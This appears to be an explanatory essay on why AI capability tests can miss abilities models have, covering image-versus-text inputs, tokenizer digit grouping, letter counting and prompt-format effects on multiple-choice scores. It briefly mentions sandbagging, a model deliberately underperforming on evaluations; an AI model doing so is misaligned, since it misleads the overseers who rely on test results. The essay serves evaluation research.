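# How the form of the input makes AI capability tests miss abilities that models have

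## What a false negative is, and how a task reaches a model

A capability test gives an AI model a set of tasks and counts how many it gets right. Developers, governments and outside evaluators use such tests to judge what a model can and cannot do. Someone first has to put each task into a form that the model accepts. This form, called the input representation, might be typed text, a picture or a record of earlier moves in a game. If it suits the model badly, the model may fail at a task it can do. The test then produces a false negative, a result that indicates an ability is absent, or below some threshold, when it is present.

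*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that accepts both text and images, on a standard set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K. The model solved 93.56% of the problems when they were typed, but only 30.71% when the same words were drawn as black text on a white picture. When the model first copied out the words in the picture and then received that copy as an ordinary typed question, it solved 94.77%. The model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves) were the same in all three runs. Anyone who had run only the picture version would have reported that the model fails about seven in ten easy problems.

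### From the evaluator's file to the model

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can follow simple code. *Debugging code world models* (2026) includes a question in which the model has to split the string `a-.-.b` wherever the separator `-.` (a hyphen and a full stop) occurs. The right answer is `a`, an empty string, and `b`.

When evaluators write down a question, they choose an encoding, meaning the symbols that represent the task. A line of code leaves them little choice, but they can present the same chess position as a list of moves or a drawing of the board. Encodings differ in how directly they show the task's structure. If a grid is written out row by row on a single line, a square and the one below it end up a full row apart in the text, and the model has to work out that they touch. The choice of encoding can greatly affect accuracy. On one set of grid puzzles, Beger,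 Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found far higher accuracy when the grids were given as digits than as pictures.

Next, a script inserts the question into a template, which adds an instruction, perhaps a few worked examples, some labels, and a required form for the answer. Prompt format means the separators, spacing, labels and answer template, which can vary without changing the content of the question. A model that has the answer can still be marked wrong because of the format. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model (one not trained to follow instructions) that cannot reply in the format a test of false beliefs requires. The same model may still give the correct completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

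Layout can matter even when the reply format is easy. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger relative of the model above, solved 94.92% of the word problems when the picture contained both the problem and the instruction, so it could evidently read the picture. It solved 4.47% when Sun and colleagues kept the problem in the picture but gave the instruction as text.

Before text reaches a language model, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, units that are often several letters or digits long, and gives the model only each token's number in a fixed list. On its own, the separator `-.` is a single token, number 14863. But the tokenizer splits `a-.-.b` into five tokens, `a`, `-`, `.-`, `.` and `b`, so number 14863 does not appear, and each copy of the separator is split across two tokens. A person can see the separator in the text, but the model has to have learned that the end of one token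 and the start of the next can form a third. *Debugging code world models* traces the model's wrong answers to this mismatch.

Words can cause trouble as well as punctuation. *Say Anything but This* (2026) points out that several different token sequences can spell the same word, so a model must also learn that these sequences mean the same thing. Tests of spelling and counting are the most likely to be affected. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a set of character-level tests, warns that evaluating models without considering the tokenizer risks "attributing tokenizer artifacts to model capability".

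If the evaluator sends a picture instead, the input has a different modality (the kind of input, such as text, image or sound). A vision encoder, a separate part of the model, turns the picture into visual tokens, and details that a human reader would barely notice can affect the model's answers. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of font could change accuracy by up to 38 percentage points, with a handwriting font lowering it the most. Illegibility does not seem to explain the effect. Two models asked to transcribe the handwriting got only 0.9% to 6.1% of words wrong, and the number of mistakes on a question did not predict whether the model would answer it correctly.

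Other groups have found similar losses. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), using larger or more standard type in the images nearly closed the gap between typed and pictured text. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced some of the words in a question with images and found a loss in every model, from 4.2% for Gemini-3-Flash to 47.4% for the much weaker InternVL2-8B. Adding blank white images while keeping all the words changed accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the extra length of the input did not cause the losses.

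A single question needs only one input, but an agent works over many turns, and software called a harness builds a new input for each one. The harness also keeps or drops the history, gives the model its tools and passes on its actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness for puzzle games that discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again at each turn. A low score under those conditions could result from the model failing to learn or from the harness discarding what it had learned.

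### A definition

Write s(M, T, r) for the score of model M on task T under representation r. Let τ be the threshold that matters, say the score at which a developer would add safeguards, and let R be the set of representations that a realistic user could supply. A test at r is a false negative if

s(M, T, r) < τ, and s(M, T, r′) ≥ τ for some r′ in R.

The model is the same M on both sides, so retraining does not count. Nor does the definition name any form as the correct one, which is just as well given the scores that Sun and colleagues recorded on the word problems:

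| Model | Typed text | Everything in a picture | Picture, typed instruction | Copy and solve in one go | Copy first, then solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.56 | 30.71 | 39.58 | 56.94 | 94.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.07 | 94.92 | 4.47 | 66.41 | 96.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.83 | 96.51 | 85.14 | 77.86 | 68.16 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.79 | 8.11 | 4.93 | 75.89 | 55.12 |

With τ at 90%, the picture test gives a false negative for Qwen3-VL-8B but not for GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four models. The two-step procedure that lets Qwen3-VL-8B pass gives a false negative for GPT-5.2, lowering its score to 68.16%. Pixtral-12B never reaches 90% in any form. At a τ of 70%, however, typed text, which most evaluators would think of as neutral, becomes the form that hides Pixtral-12B's ability. Whether a form gives a false negative therefore depends on both the model and the threshold.

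The contents of R depend on what "realistic user" means. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, distinguish two kinds of risk, which call for different sets R. If the risk is that people will misuse a model, only the abilities that people can elicit matter, and the evaluator has to be at least as resourceful as the attackers. If the risk is a misaligned model acting on its own, R should also cover any forms the model might arrange for itself, and nobody knows how to list those.

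Scores come from finite sets of questions, so if an evaluator tries forty formats and reports the best score, that score will reflect some luck as well as any ability the other formats missed.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

Take a model's capability at a task to be its best score over all the forms open to a realistic user:

C(M, T) = max s(M, T, r), over r in R.

Any single test then gives a score no higher than C. A score above τ in one form is therefore enough to show that C is above τ. If the score is below τ, C could still lie anywhere between that score and 100%. To show that C is below τ, the evaluator would have to show that every form in R gives a score below τ.

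Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has got the best out of a model. Better prompts, new software around the model or further training may later turn a failure into a success. A low score might also come from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model or its developer.

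They go a little too far in writing that a success "conclusively establishes" a capability. A model may have seen the question in training, guessed right from four options, or used a shortcut that works only on the test set. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, treat both successes and failures as evidence that later findings can overturn, which seems right. The asymmetry between the two remains, but it is weaker. An evaluator can usually settle whether a suspicious success is real with a few rounds of new questions, while checking a failure means continuing to look for a form of the task that nobody has thought of yet.

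### Performance and competence

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when asked to use that knowledge. A native speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim".

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, brought the distinction to machine learning with examples from infants and apes. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity. But in a test that does not depend on motor control, they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support, which suggests they know that objects fall. Researchers suspected that chimpanzees fail at speech because of their vocal tract, so they taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. Nim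 learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. His failure is stronger evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak would be, because signing does not depend on the vocal tract.

Some machine failures remain even after such obstacles are removed. Firestone cites image-recognition networks of the 2010s that performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The images were simple, and people and machines chose between the same two answers. On one such problem, the best network was not significantly above chance even after a million training examples. The distinction therefore does not excuse every failure, but it does mean that evaluators should remove the obvious obstacles before concluding that a model lacks an ability.

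Millière and Rathkopf avoid the word "knowledge", which is awkward to apply to a language model. They instead define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They call the habit of reading every failure as a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight". Their ideal conditions allow more than the set R above, so a model might have a competence that no realistic user could bring out. That competence would not matter for a test of misuse.

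When a model fails to show an ability it has, the cause is often an auxiliary task demand, meaning a difficulty in the test that is unrelated to the ability being measured. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took the term from research on children. They insist that a test with fewer such demands is purer, which is different from being easier. For example, using bigger numbers makes an arithmetic test harder, while putting the same sums in a story changes the auxiliary demands but not the arithmetic.

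Hu and Frank gave 13 open models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, two versions of each test, one more demanding than the other. In one test, the more demanding version required the model to say which word was most likely to come next in a passage, while the less demanding version measured the probability the model gave to the right word. In another, the model had to write out the answer to a reasoning problem in the more demanding version, while the less demanding version compared the probabilities it gave to several listed answers. Models generally scored lower on the more demanding versions. The drop tended to be larger for smaller models, and this effect of model size was statistically significant in three of the four domains. Early in the training of one model, the less demanding versions also detected abilities that the more demanding ones missed.

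An evaluator who compares a weak model with a strong one on a demanding format will therefore tend to overstate the difference in their abilities. Strong models may also be affected. Hu and Frank tested base models from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-5.2 has a gap of nearly thirty points in the table above.

### When the new form does part of the work

A serious objection is that whoever prepared the second form may have done some of the task, so the second form may not have uncovered an ability. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) raised this objection in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* against the AI programs of their day, which were given ready-made representations. They argued that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle, so a program that starts from a tidy description has skipped part of the problem.

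The usual safeguard is a re-encoding test, which gives the same model the same task in another form that adds no information about the answer. Taken literally, that condition is too weak, because it would allow a tester to print the total beside a sum. The total follows from the sum, so it strictly adds no information, but the model no longer has to do the addition. A better check is whether the conversion could be done without regard to the question. A program can put spaces between the letters of any text, whatever the question is. Redrawing a puzzle so that the important objects stand out fails the check, because the person redrawing it has to begin solving it.

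Even a blind conversion may remove the ability being tested. Typing out the text in a picture is harmless if the evaluator wants to know whether a model can do arithmetic, but it defeats the purpose if the question is whether the model can reason about text in pictures without help. The Qwen3-VL-8B case is comparatively easy to interpret because the model did its own copying. The only outside help was the decision to split the task in two.

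A dispute over grammar shows how hard this distinction can be to make. Vittoria Dentella and two colleagues asked several language models whether 80 English sentences were grammatical and concluded that the models could not tell. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) retested the claim by pairing each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue and checking which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. Accuracy was at or near the maximum on every construction but one, which people also do badly on.

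Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, answered that this was a different task, because it involved comparing two sentences instead of judging one. The best single probability cut-off they found for judging sentences one at a time was right only 58% to 60% of the time.

Both results can be correct. A sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are. A single cut-off, unlike matched pairs, does not control for these factors, so it is a harsh test of grammatical knowledge. But Leivada and colleagues are right that ranking a pair of sentences is a different ability from judging a single sentence. Whether the first test was a false negative depends on which of these abilities the evaluator meant by T. It also depends on R, since users of many commercial models cannot read the probabilities.

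### Form, tools, thinking time and training

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its best performance. An evaluator can change the input, give the model tools such as a Python interpreter, let it write out more reasoning before it answers, or train it further. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites work by the independent evaluator METR in which differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain agentic tasks. Because elicitation includes all of these methods, a large effect of elicitation doesn't by itself show that the form of the input matters.

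Changing how a task is represented leaves the model, its tools and the amount of reasoning it is allowed unchanged. A tool adds an ability from outside the model. If a model counts letters by running a program, it has shown that it can write the program, but not that it can count letters unaided. Extra thinking time lets the same weights do more computation, which Millière and Rathkopf treat as a separate factor from task demands. It does not always help, as *SyntaxBench* found when switching on the reasoning mode of Qwen3.6-27B lowered its accuracy at recognising palindromes by 6.6 percentage points. Further training changes the weights, so strictly it produces a different model, and a later success may reflect something that training taught it.

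Real cases usually mix these. When Sun and colleagues moved questions from text to pictures, most models wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter and skipped the step-by-step working, even though their reasoning allowance had not been cut. The picture test is still a false negative for Qwen3-VL-8B by the definition above, since the model passes with typed text and the same settings, but it failed because the picture led it to reason less. An evaluator who saw only the short wrong answers might have concluded that the model couldn't read the pictures. Sun and colleagues also closed the gap by training models on reasoning the models themselves had written for the typed questions, paired with the pictures. This training probably taught them little new arithmetic, but it did change their weights, so the run in which Qwen3-VL-8B copied out the question and then solved it is better evidence of hidden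 ability.

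## Adding numbers and counting letters when tokens hide the digits and letters

Sums are useful for finding false negatives caused by the tokenizer, because each sum has one right answer and a comma can move the token boundaries without changing the numbers.

### How three-digit tokens misalign a sum

The tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits. It splits a long number into groups of three from the left, so any shorter group ends up on the right. People group digits from the right, so the last group always holds the hundreds, tens and units. Singh and Strouse (2024) compared the two directions in *Tokenization counts*, using sums such as 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536.

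| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right (8,302,080) |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 / 208 / 0 | 8 / 302 / 080 |
| Second number | 352 / 945 / 6 | 3 / 529 / 456 |
| Answer | 118 / 315 / 36 | 11 / 831 / 536 |

When the digits are grouped from the right, each column can be added separately: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831, and 8 + 3 = 11. Other sums may also require carrying a 1 to the next column on the left.

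When the digits are grouped from the left, the two numbers still line up with each other, but the answer has an extra digit, so its groups shift. The first column gives 830 + 352 = 1182, and a carry from the second column makes it 1183. The answer's first token holds only three digits, 118, so the 3 starts the second token. The second column gives 208 + 945 = 1153. Its leading 1 is the carry, the 15 completes the second token (315), and the final 3 starts the last token (36). The second and last tokens therefore each combine digits from two columns.

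The trouble comes when the answer has an extra digit. In 1302080 + 3529456 = 4831536, the answer is as long as the numbers being added, so the groups line up even when cut from the left (130 / 208 / 0 plus 352 / 945 / 6 gives 483 / 153 / 6).

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with and without commas

Singh and Strouse could send OpenAI's models only text, so they used commas to control how numbers were split into tokens. No token in the vocabulary contains both a digit and a comma, so writing 8,302,080 forces the tokenizer to split the number at the commas. They gave the models random addition problems using numbers with seven to nine digits, after eight solved examples in the same format. On 90 problems, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 75.6% without commas and 97.8% with them. GPT-4 from the same month improved from 84.4% to 98.9%.

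They then gave GPT-3.5 a larger set of 1,300 problems, also controlling the length of the answer. When the numbers were written with commas, it missed 25 problems. Without commas, it missed 56 of the 900 problems whose answer was as long as one of the numbers being added, and 367 of the 400 whose answer was longer than both.

Commas might instead help because they are common in written numbers, or because they lengthen the input and so give the model more computation. Singh and Strouse tested both explanations. Other separators worked about as well as commas, even in odd strings like 8#302#080. Separators placed from the left, as in 830,208,0, lengthened the input by the same amount but did not produce the gain, and often lowered accuracy. Adding spaces around the plus and equals signs did not help either. The gain therefore seems to come from the position of the boundaries.

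When the solved examples showed GPT-3.5 how to rewrite the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the commas were already there. Putting commas only in the answer helped less, so the model also needed them in the question to get the full benefit.

This is a clear false negative. A program can insert commas into any number without knowing the question, so the conversion does none of the addition. An evaluator who used plain digits and a 90% threshold would have missed an ability that GPT-3.5 had.

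### What the regular errors show

On the 400 problems with longer answers, every wrong answer from GPT-3.5 had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, apart from the 0.5% of answers that were invalid or had the wrong length. In the worked sum, that would mean writing 118 correctly and then getting the 3 wrong. The 3 is part of the first column's sum but falls in the answer's second token.

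A model that could not add would probably make mistakes throughout the answer, and more of them in sums with more carries. Singh and Strouse found no clear relation between accuracy and the number of carries. They took the regular pattern of errors as a sign that the model follows some systematic procedure rather than just producing something close to the sums it saw in training. That seems the better explanation, although they did not examine the model's internal workings, and the values the model gave for the wrong fourth digit looked fairly random.

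Most of the remaining errors also occurred at token boundaries. Of the 25 mistakes with commas, 24 were off by one, always in the last digit of a token. So carrying from one token to the next remains somewhat difficult even when the digit groups are well aligned.

### Numbers in newer models

Later versions of GPT-3.5 had the same weakness. The gap was much smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but larger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is a smaller model. They suggest that larger models are better at overcoming an awkward tokenizer.

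Some developers have changed the tokenizer instead. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a new model whose tokenizer groups digits from the right, citing Singh and Strouse for this choice. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, Meta's early Llama models and the Qwen models use one token per digit, which prevents this misalignment. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models still have tokens for up to three digits.

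A model can still struggle with how numbers are written even when each digit has its own token. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, gave four large models 336 arithmetic problems with the numbers written in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only one of the four to read digits singly, did consistently badly when the numbers contained separators. The researchers think tokenization contributed to the result but cannot fully explain it. Some of the models were at least as accurate on numbers with ordinary English commas as on plain digits.

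Other formats lowered accuracy, and the position of the token boundaries cannot fully explain why. Many European countries write 922.436,38 where English speakers write 922,436.38. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits both at the same places, but the models did worst with the European format when they had to answer in the same format as the question. Reddy and colleagues point out that groups of digits separated by full stops often appear in training data as internet addresses rather than as numbers to be added. Some of the errors may also be misreadings, because 4.359 can mean either a little over four thousand or a little over four. Showing the models two solved examples raised accuracy by 20% to 60%.

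Accuracy fell far more when Reddy and colleagues changed the digits themselves. Writing the numbers in 20 other scripts, such as Bengali or Thai, lowered it by about 66% to 87% on average, depending on the model. Yet the models could usually read those digits. When asked only to convert the numbers into ordinary digits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 92% of the time and GPT-4o 89%. They could also do the sums in ordinary digits, so many of the failures came from having to do both at once.

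Giving the models a list that matched each foreign digit to an ordinary one improved their results the most. Such a list adds information, so it would not pass a strict re-encoding test. But the models could mostly have produced it themselves, and it contained none of the arithmetic. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from ability the models already had, except in very rare scripts such as Osmanya, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could hardly read. Reddy and colleagues did not ask the models to convert the numbers first and then calculate, the step that restored GPT-3.5's performance.

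### Counting letters with separators between them

In 2024, many people noticed that leading chatbots could not count the letter "r" in "strawberry". GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts the word into `st`, `raw` and `berry`, and the model receives a number for each piece. Those numbers don't show that `berry` contains two r's, so the model needs to have learned that to count correctly.

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, tested whether separating the letters in a string helps a model count them. They generated random strings of a's and b's and asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, how many times one of the letters appeared. They wrote each string in four ways: unchanged, with spaces between the letters, with commas and spaces, and with each letter in quotation marks and separated by commas. Only the quotation marks reliably gave each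 letter its own token, since a space or comma often merges with the letter beside it. The model either answered at once or followed instructions to go through the string and keep a running count. It could not use tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the letter "a", with 1,000 strings in each length range.

| Form of the string | 10–20 letters, immediate answer | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, immediate answer | 30–40 letters, running count |
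|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separators | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

On the longer strings, separating the letters barely helped when the model had to answer immediately, and having it keep a running count did not help when the letters were not separated. Doing both raised accuracy from 6.4% to 56.1%.

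Separators helped other models too. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept a running count on strings of 30 to 40 letters, its accuracy rose from 50.6% without separators to 91.4% with commas and spaces. Its accuracy with quotation marks was slightly lower, at 87.3%, perhaps because they made its written working longer. In a follow-up paper, *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that quotation marks raised Qwen Turbo's accuracy from 16.2% to 68.1%.

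The follow-up also tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, which got 50% of the unseparated strings right. The group concluded that extra reasoning does not make up for a poor tokenizer. The evidence does not support a conclusion that strong, because they never gave o1 the separated strings. o1 also scored far above the 2.0% that GPT-4o mini got on unseparated strings of the same length.

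Separators did much less for some other tasks. When GPT-4o mini sorted 15 to 20 letters into alphabetical order, listing the letters separately raised its accuracy from 0.4% to 1.1%. Separators helped more with sorting five to ten digits, where accuracy rose from 56.2% to 84.4%. So the tokenizer hid some ability to handle short strings of digits, but there is little sign that it hid an ability to sort long strings of letters.

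Whether the letter-counting result is a false negative depends on what the evaluator wanted to test. Separating the letters does none of the counting for the model, so it is fair in a test of counting. But it does spell out the string, so a model that needs separators has not shown that it can find the letters inside a word. Boman (2026) makes a similar point in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, calling separated letters an aid that changes the input. A stricter test would feed the model different tokens that spell the same string, but few commercial services allow this.

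### Whether the tokenizer is to blame

Several researchers think the tokenizer gets too much of the blame. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, asked eight models to count every letter in 10,000 English words and answer immediately. GPT-4o, the best of them, made a mistake in 17% of the words. Four smaller models, with roughly 7 to 11 billion parameters, made mistakes in 63% to 74%.

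The models rarely listed letters that were not in the word, and they made most of their mistakes on letters that appeared more than once. The correlation between errors and the number of repeated letters ranged from 0.45 to 0.72, depending on the model, compared with only 0.14 to 0.30 for the number of tokens. When a letter appeared exactly twice, the error rate was similar whether both copies were in one token or in two. Fu and colleagues concluded that the main problem is the counting itself.

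Later work supports them in part. *CharBench* (2025) also found that accuracy depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer split the word. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model counted the items in a list more accurately when they were random strings, even though these took about four times as many tokens as the items in the comparison lists. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, so this does not show that extra tokens help. But the models also made odd errors that tokens do not easily explain. In one test with 11 items, a Qwen model answered 12 in 85% of cases.

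Fu and colleagues are right that counting is difficult for models, but their comparison cannot rule out the tokenizer as a cause. The model had to identify the letters inside each token whether or not the two copies of a letter shared one, and the group had no condition in which each letter stood alone. They also required an immediate answer. Zhang's group found that separators helped little with long strings under that condition, as one would expect if counting were the main obstacle. Once the model could keep a running count, the tokenizer became the main obstacle, so the two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

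It would be wrong, in any case, to say that tokens make letters impossible to count. Boman gives a short proof. Joining the tokens gives back the word, and every letter belongs to exactly one token, so the count for the word is the sum of the counts for its tokens. For the letter "r" in "strawberry":

count(`st`) + count(`raw`) + count(`berry`) = 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

A tokenizer has a finite vocabulary, so a model could in principle store how many of each letter every token contains and add up the counts. The tokenizer therefore hides the letters but preserves the information needed to count them. The proof does not show whether any particular model has learned those counts, and Boman reports no experiments.

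Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for letter counts inside small open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to say whether a letter appeared once, twice or three times in a word, with no room for reasoning, and most did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the count from the models' internal activity. In most layers the probes were right more than 80% of the time, and they often recovered the right count when the model's answer was wrong. The last layers tended to favour a default answer, which for one Qwen model was always "1".

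This suggests that the models had learned a good deal about spelling but failed to use it. It is weaker evidence of a hidden ability than the comma experiment, because a probe is trained to find the answer and can pick up information that the model has no way of using. Datta and colleagues did not find a prompt that made these models count correctly, and an ordinary user cannot attach a probe to a model.

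### What newer models can do

Current open models do well on many simple letter tasks. In *SyntaxBench*, the models with at least 27 billion parameters usually scored 90% or more at finding a word's length, checking whether it contains a letter, recognising palindromes and picking the longest of several strings. With four examples and reasoning switched off, the Qwen3.5 models' accuracy at finding a string's length rose from 69.8% at 2 billion parameters to 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion. Tools and written reasoning cannot explain that rise, so it must come from the models' size and training.

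The tokenizer still has some effect. Without examples or reasoning, accuracy on the length of English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With reasoning on, it fell from 100% to 75%. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, which could account for much of the drop. Comparing English words with random strings of the same length is more informative. The random strings had about 1.9 characters per token, against 3.2 for English, so more of their letters were visible. Across all tasks, *SyntaxBench* found a significant difference between English and random text in only 25 of 197 comparisons, but the random text was easier in 23 of those 25.

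Reasoning lets models do some tasks that they otherwise fail completely. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) gave models a list of keystrokes, including backspaces, and asked what text would be left. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which do not reason before answering, got none of these right. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 94% and GPT-5 got 100%. The reasoning models often spelled out the tokens letter by letter in their working, which gave them a version of the input with the letters separated. DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 2,102 tokens on the keystroke tasks, compared with 21 for DeepSeek-V3.

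That solution requires letting the model reason for long enough. When OpenAI's o4-mini had to restore text in which look-alike characters had replaced some of the letters, it succeeded 47% of the time on the high reasoning setting and 20% on the low one. An evaluator who limits reasoning to save money can therefore cause failures that the model could otherwise avoid. Even with reasoning, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs got none of the backspace questions right.

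Developers can also teach spelling directly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added information about each token's letters to the numbers that represent the token inside the model. This improved letter counting by 14.8%, but both the new model and the ordinary one scored 0% at writing words backwards. Because the two models were trained differently, the improvement does not show that the ordinary one had a hidden ability.

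Tools make the problem unimportant for most users, because a model that can run Python can count the letters in a word with one line of code. This does not show that the model can count them without tools.

One task in *SyntaxBench* remains almost unsolved. The model receives a text of 200 to 500 words and two character positions, and must copy exactly the text between them. With four examples, the best model succeeded 6.75% of the time, even with reasoning on. To show that this is a false negative, the same model would have to succeed with the text in another form. Printing a number beside every character would probably help, but then the model would no longer have to count.

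## Multiple-choice tests and chess games under different prompt formats

Putting commas in a number changes how the model receives it. Evaluators also choose how to lay out the text around a question, which can change a score even when the question's wording stays the same. Multiple-choice tests show this well because the model has to produce only one letter.

### How an evaluator reads the answer

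Here is a chemistry question, adapted from an example in *Mind the Gap* (2025), in two layouts.

```
In which form does silicon most often occur in nature?
A. Metallic element
B. Sulfide
C. Fluoride
D. Oxide
Answer:
```

```
A. Metallic element
B. Sulfide
C. Fluoride
D. Oxide
In which form does silicon most often occur in nature?
Answer:
```

A person who knows that sand is mostly silicon dioxide would choose D whether the question or the choices came first. But Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, did worse when the choices came first. *Mind the Gap* tested it on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and it answered 61.5% of questions correctly with the question first and 44.5% with the choices first.

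Those scores come from the probability the model gives each possible next token. The evaluator compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D after `Answer:` and counts the most likely letter as the model's answer. The model doesn't write anything, and the method returns a letter even if the most likely next token was "The".

The evaluator can instead let the model write a reply, then use a program to find the letter in it or a second model to judge whether the reply is right. The evaluator can also leave out the letters and compare the probabilities of the answer texts, such as "Oxide". *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports that one model can score very differently on the same questions depending on whether the evaluator scores letters or answer texts, and that neither method is always better.

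Multiple-choice scores can be too high as well as too low. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which models exploited the answer options or picked the least wrong one.

### The space before the answer letter

Even the space after `Answer:` can matter. In Llama 3.1's tokenizer, `D` is token 35, while `D` with a space in front of it is token 423. An evaluator can end the prompt with a space and look up the probability of token 35, or end it at the colon and look up the probability of token 423. Both produce the line `Answer: D`, and published papers are split between the two.

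*Mind the Gap* compared these methods on 15 open models. Every model scored higher on MMLU when the space was part of the letter's token, and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of them. Most of the gains were small, and the largest was 2.5 points. But Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points on HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible ending to a passage.

Small gains can still change a ranking. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B on MMLU by 82.3% to 81.9% when the space was separate from the letter, and trailed 82.6% to 83.2% when the two were joined. The models' scores were so close that neither ranking is strong evidence of which has more knowledge.

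The effect probably occurs because tokenizers usually join a space to the letter after it, so a prompt that ends in a space produces a token sequence that was rare in training. The effect disappeared when numbers replaced the letters, because the tokenizer always separates a space from a digit. It also shrank when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step before answering. The model's accuracy was then about 70% with either method, and the remaining difference was not significant.

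### The character between solved examples

In the best-known early study of prompt format, from 2023, Melanie Sclar and three colleagues changed the formatting, but not the meaning, of prompts that contained solved examples. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, now an old model, differed by 76 percentage points between formats on one task. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) credits them with the argument that reporting results from a single format can misrepresent a model's quality.

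Evaluators often put a few solved questions before the one they want answered. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character separating the questions, trying 30 options that included a line break, a comma and a hash sign. On MMLU, scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The score of the larger Llama-3.1-70B still varied by 16 points.

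The size of the effect depended heavily on the test. The same four models' scores varied by only 1.8 to 10.5 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but by 5 to 40 points on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Llama-3.1-70B's score varied the most on CommonsenseQA.

In Su and colleagues' full MMLU results for the three smaller models, the choice of separator changed which model came first. Qwen led Gemma by 65.0% to 60.2% with an exclamation mark, and Gemma led Qwen by 49.2% to 41.5% with a hash sign. But Llama-3.1-8B did not come first with any of the 30 separators, so these results don't support the paper's claim that an evaluator can put any model in the lead by choosing the right separator.

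The set-up may also have suited the models badly. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 52% with its best separator, whereas *Mind the Gap* got at least 67% from the same model without giving it any examples. One reason may be that Su's group removed the usual space between `Answer:` and the letter. They also gave the smaller Llama-3.2-3B some ordinary further training, after which it scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU across all 30 separators. So the separator does not always matter, and the large differences may depend partly on how a model was trained and on other details of the prompt.

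### Why the separator matters, and a partial remedy

To look for a cause, Su's group used a simpler task in which the examples work like a dictionary and the model has to look up one entry. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. By the group's measure, the model's output depended 25% more on the right entry when the separator was a line break than when it was a space. They concluded that a good separator steers the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs earlier tokens, towards the relevant part of the input.

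That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The measurement removes parts of the input and tracks how much the output changes. A model that looks up the right entry will depend more on that entry, whatever made the lookup succeed. The comparison also covers just one model, one task and two separators.

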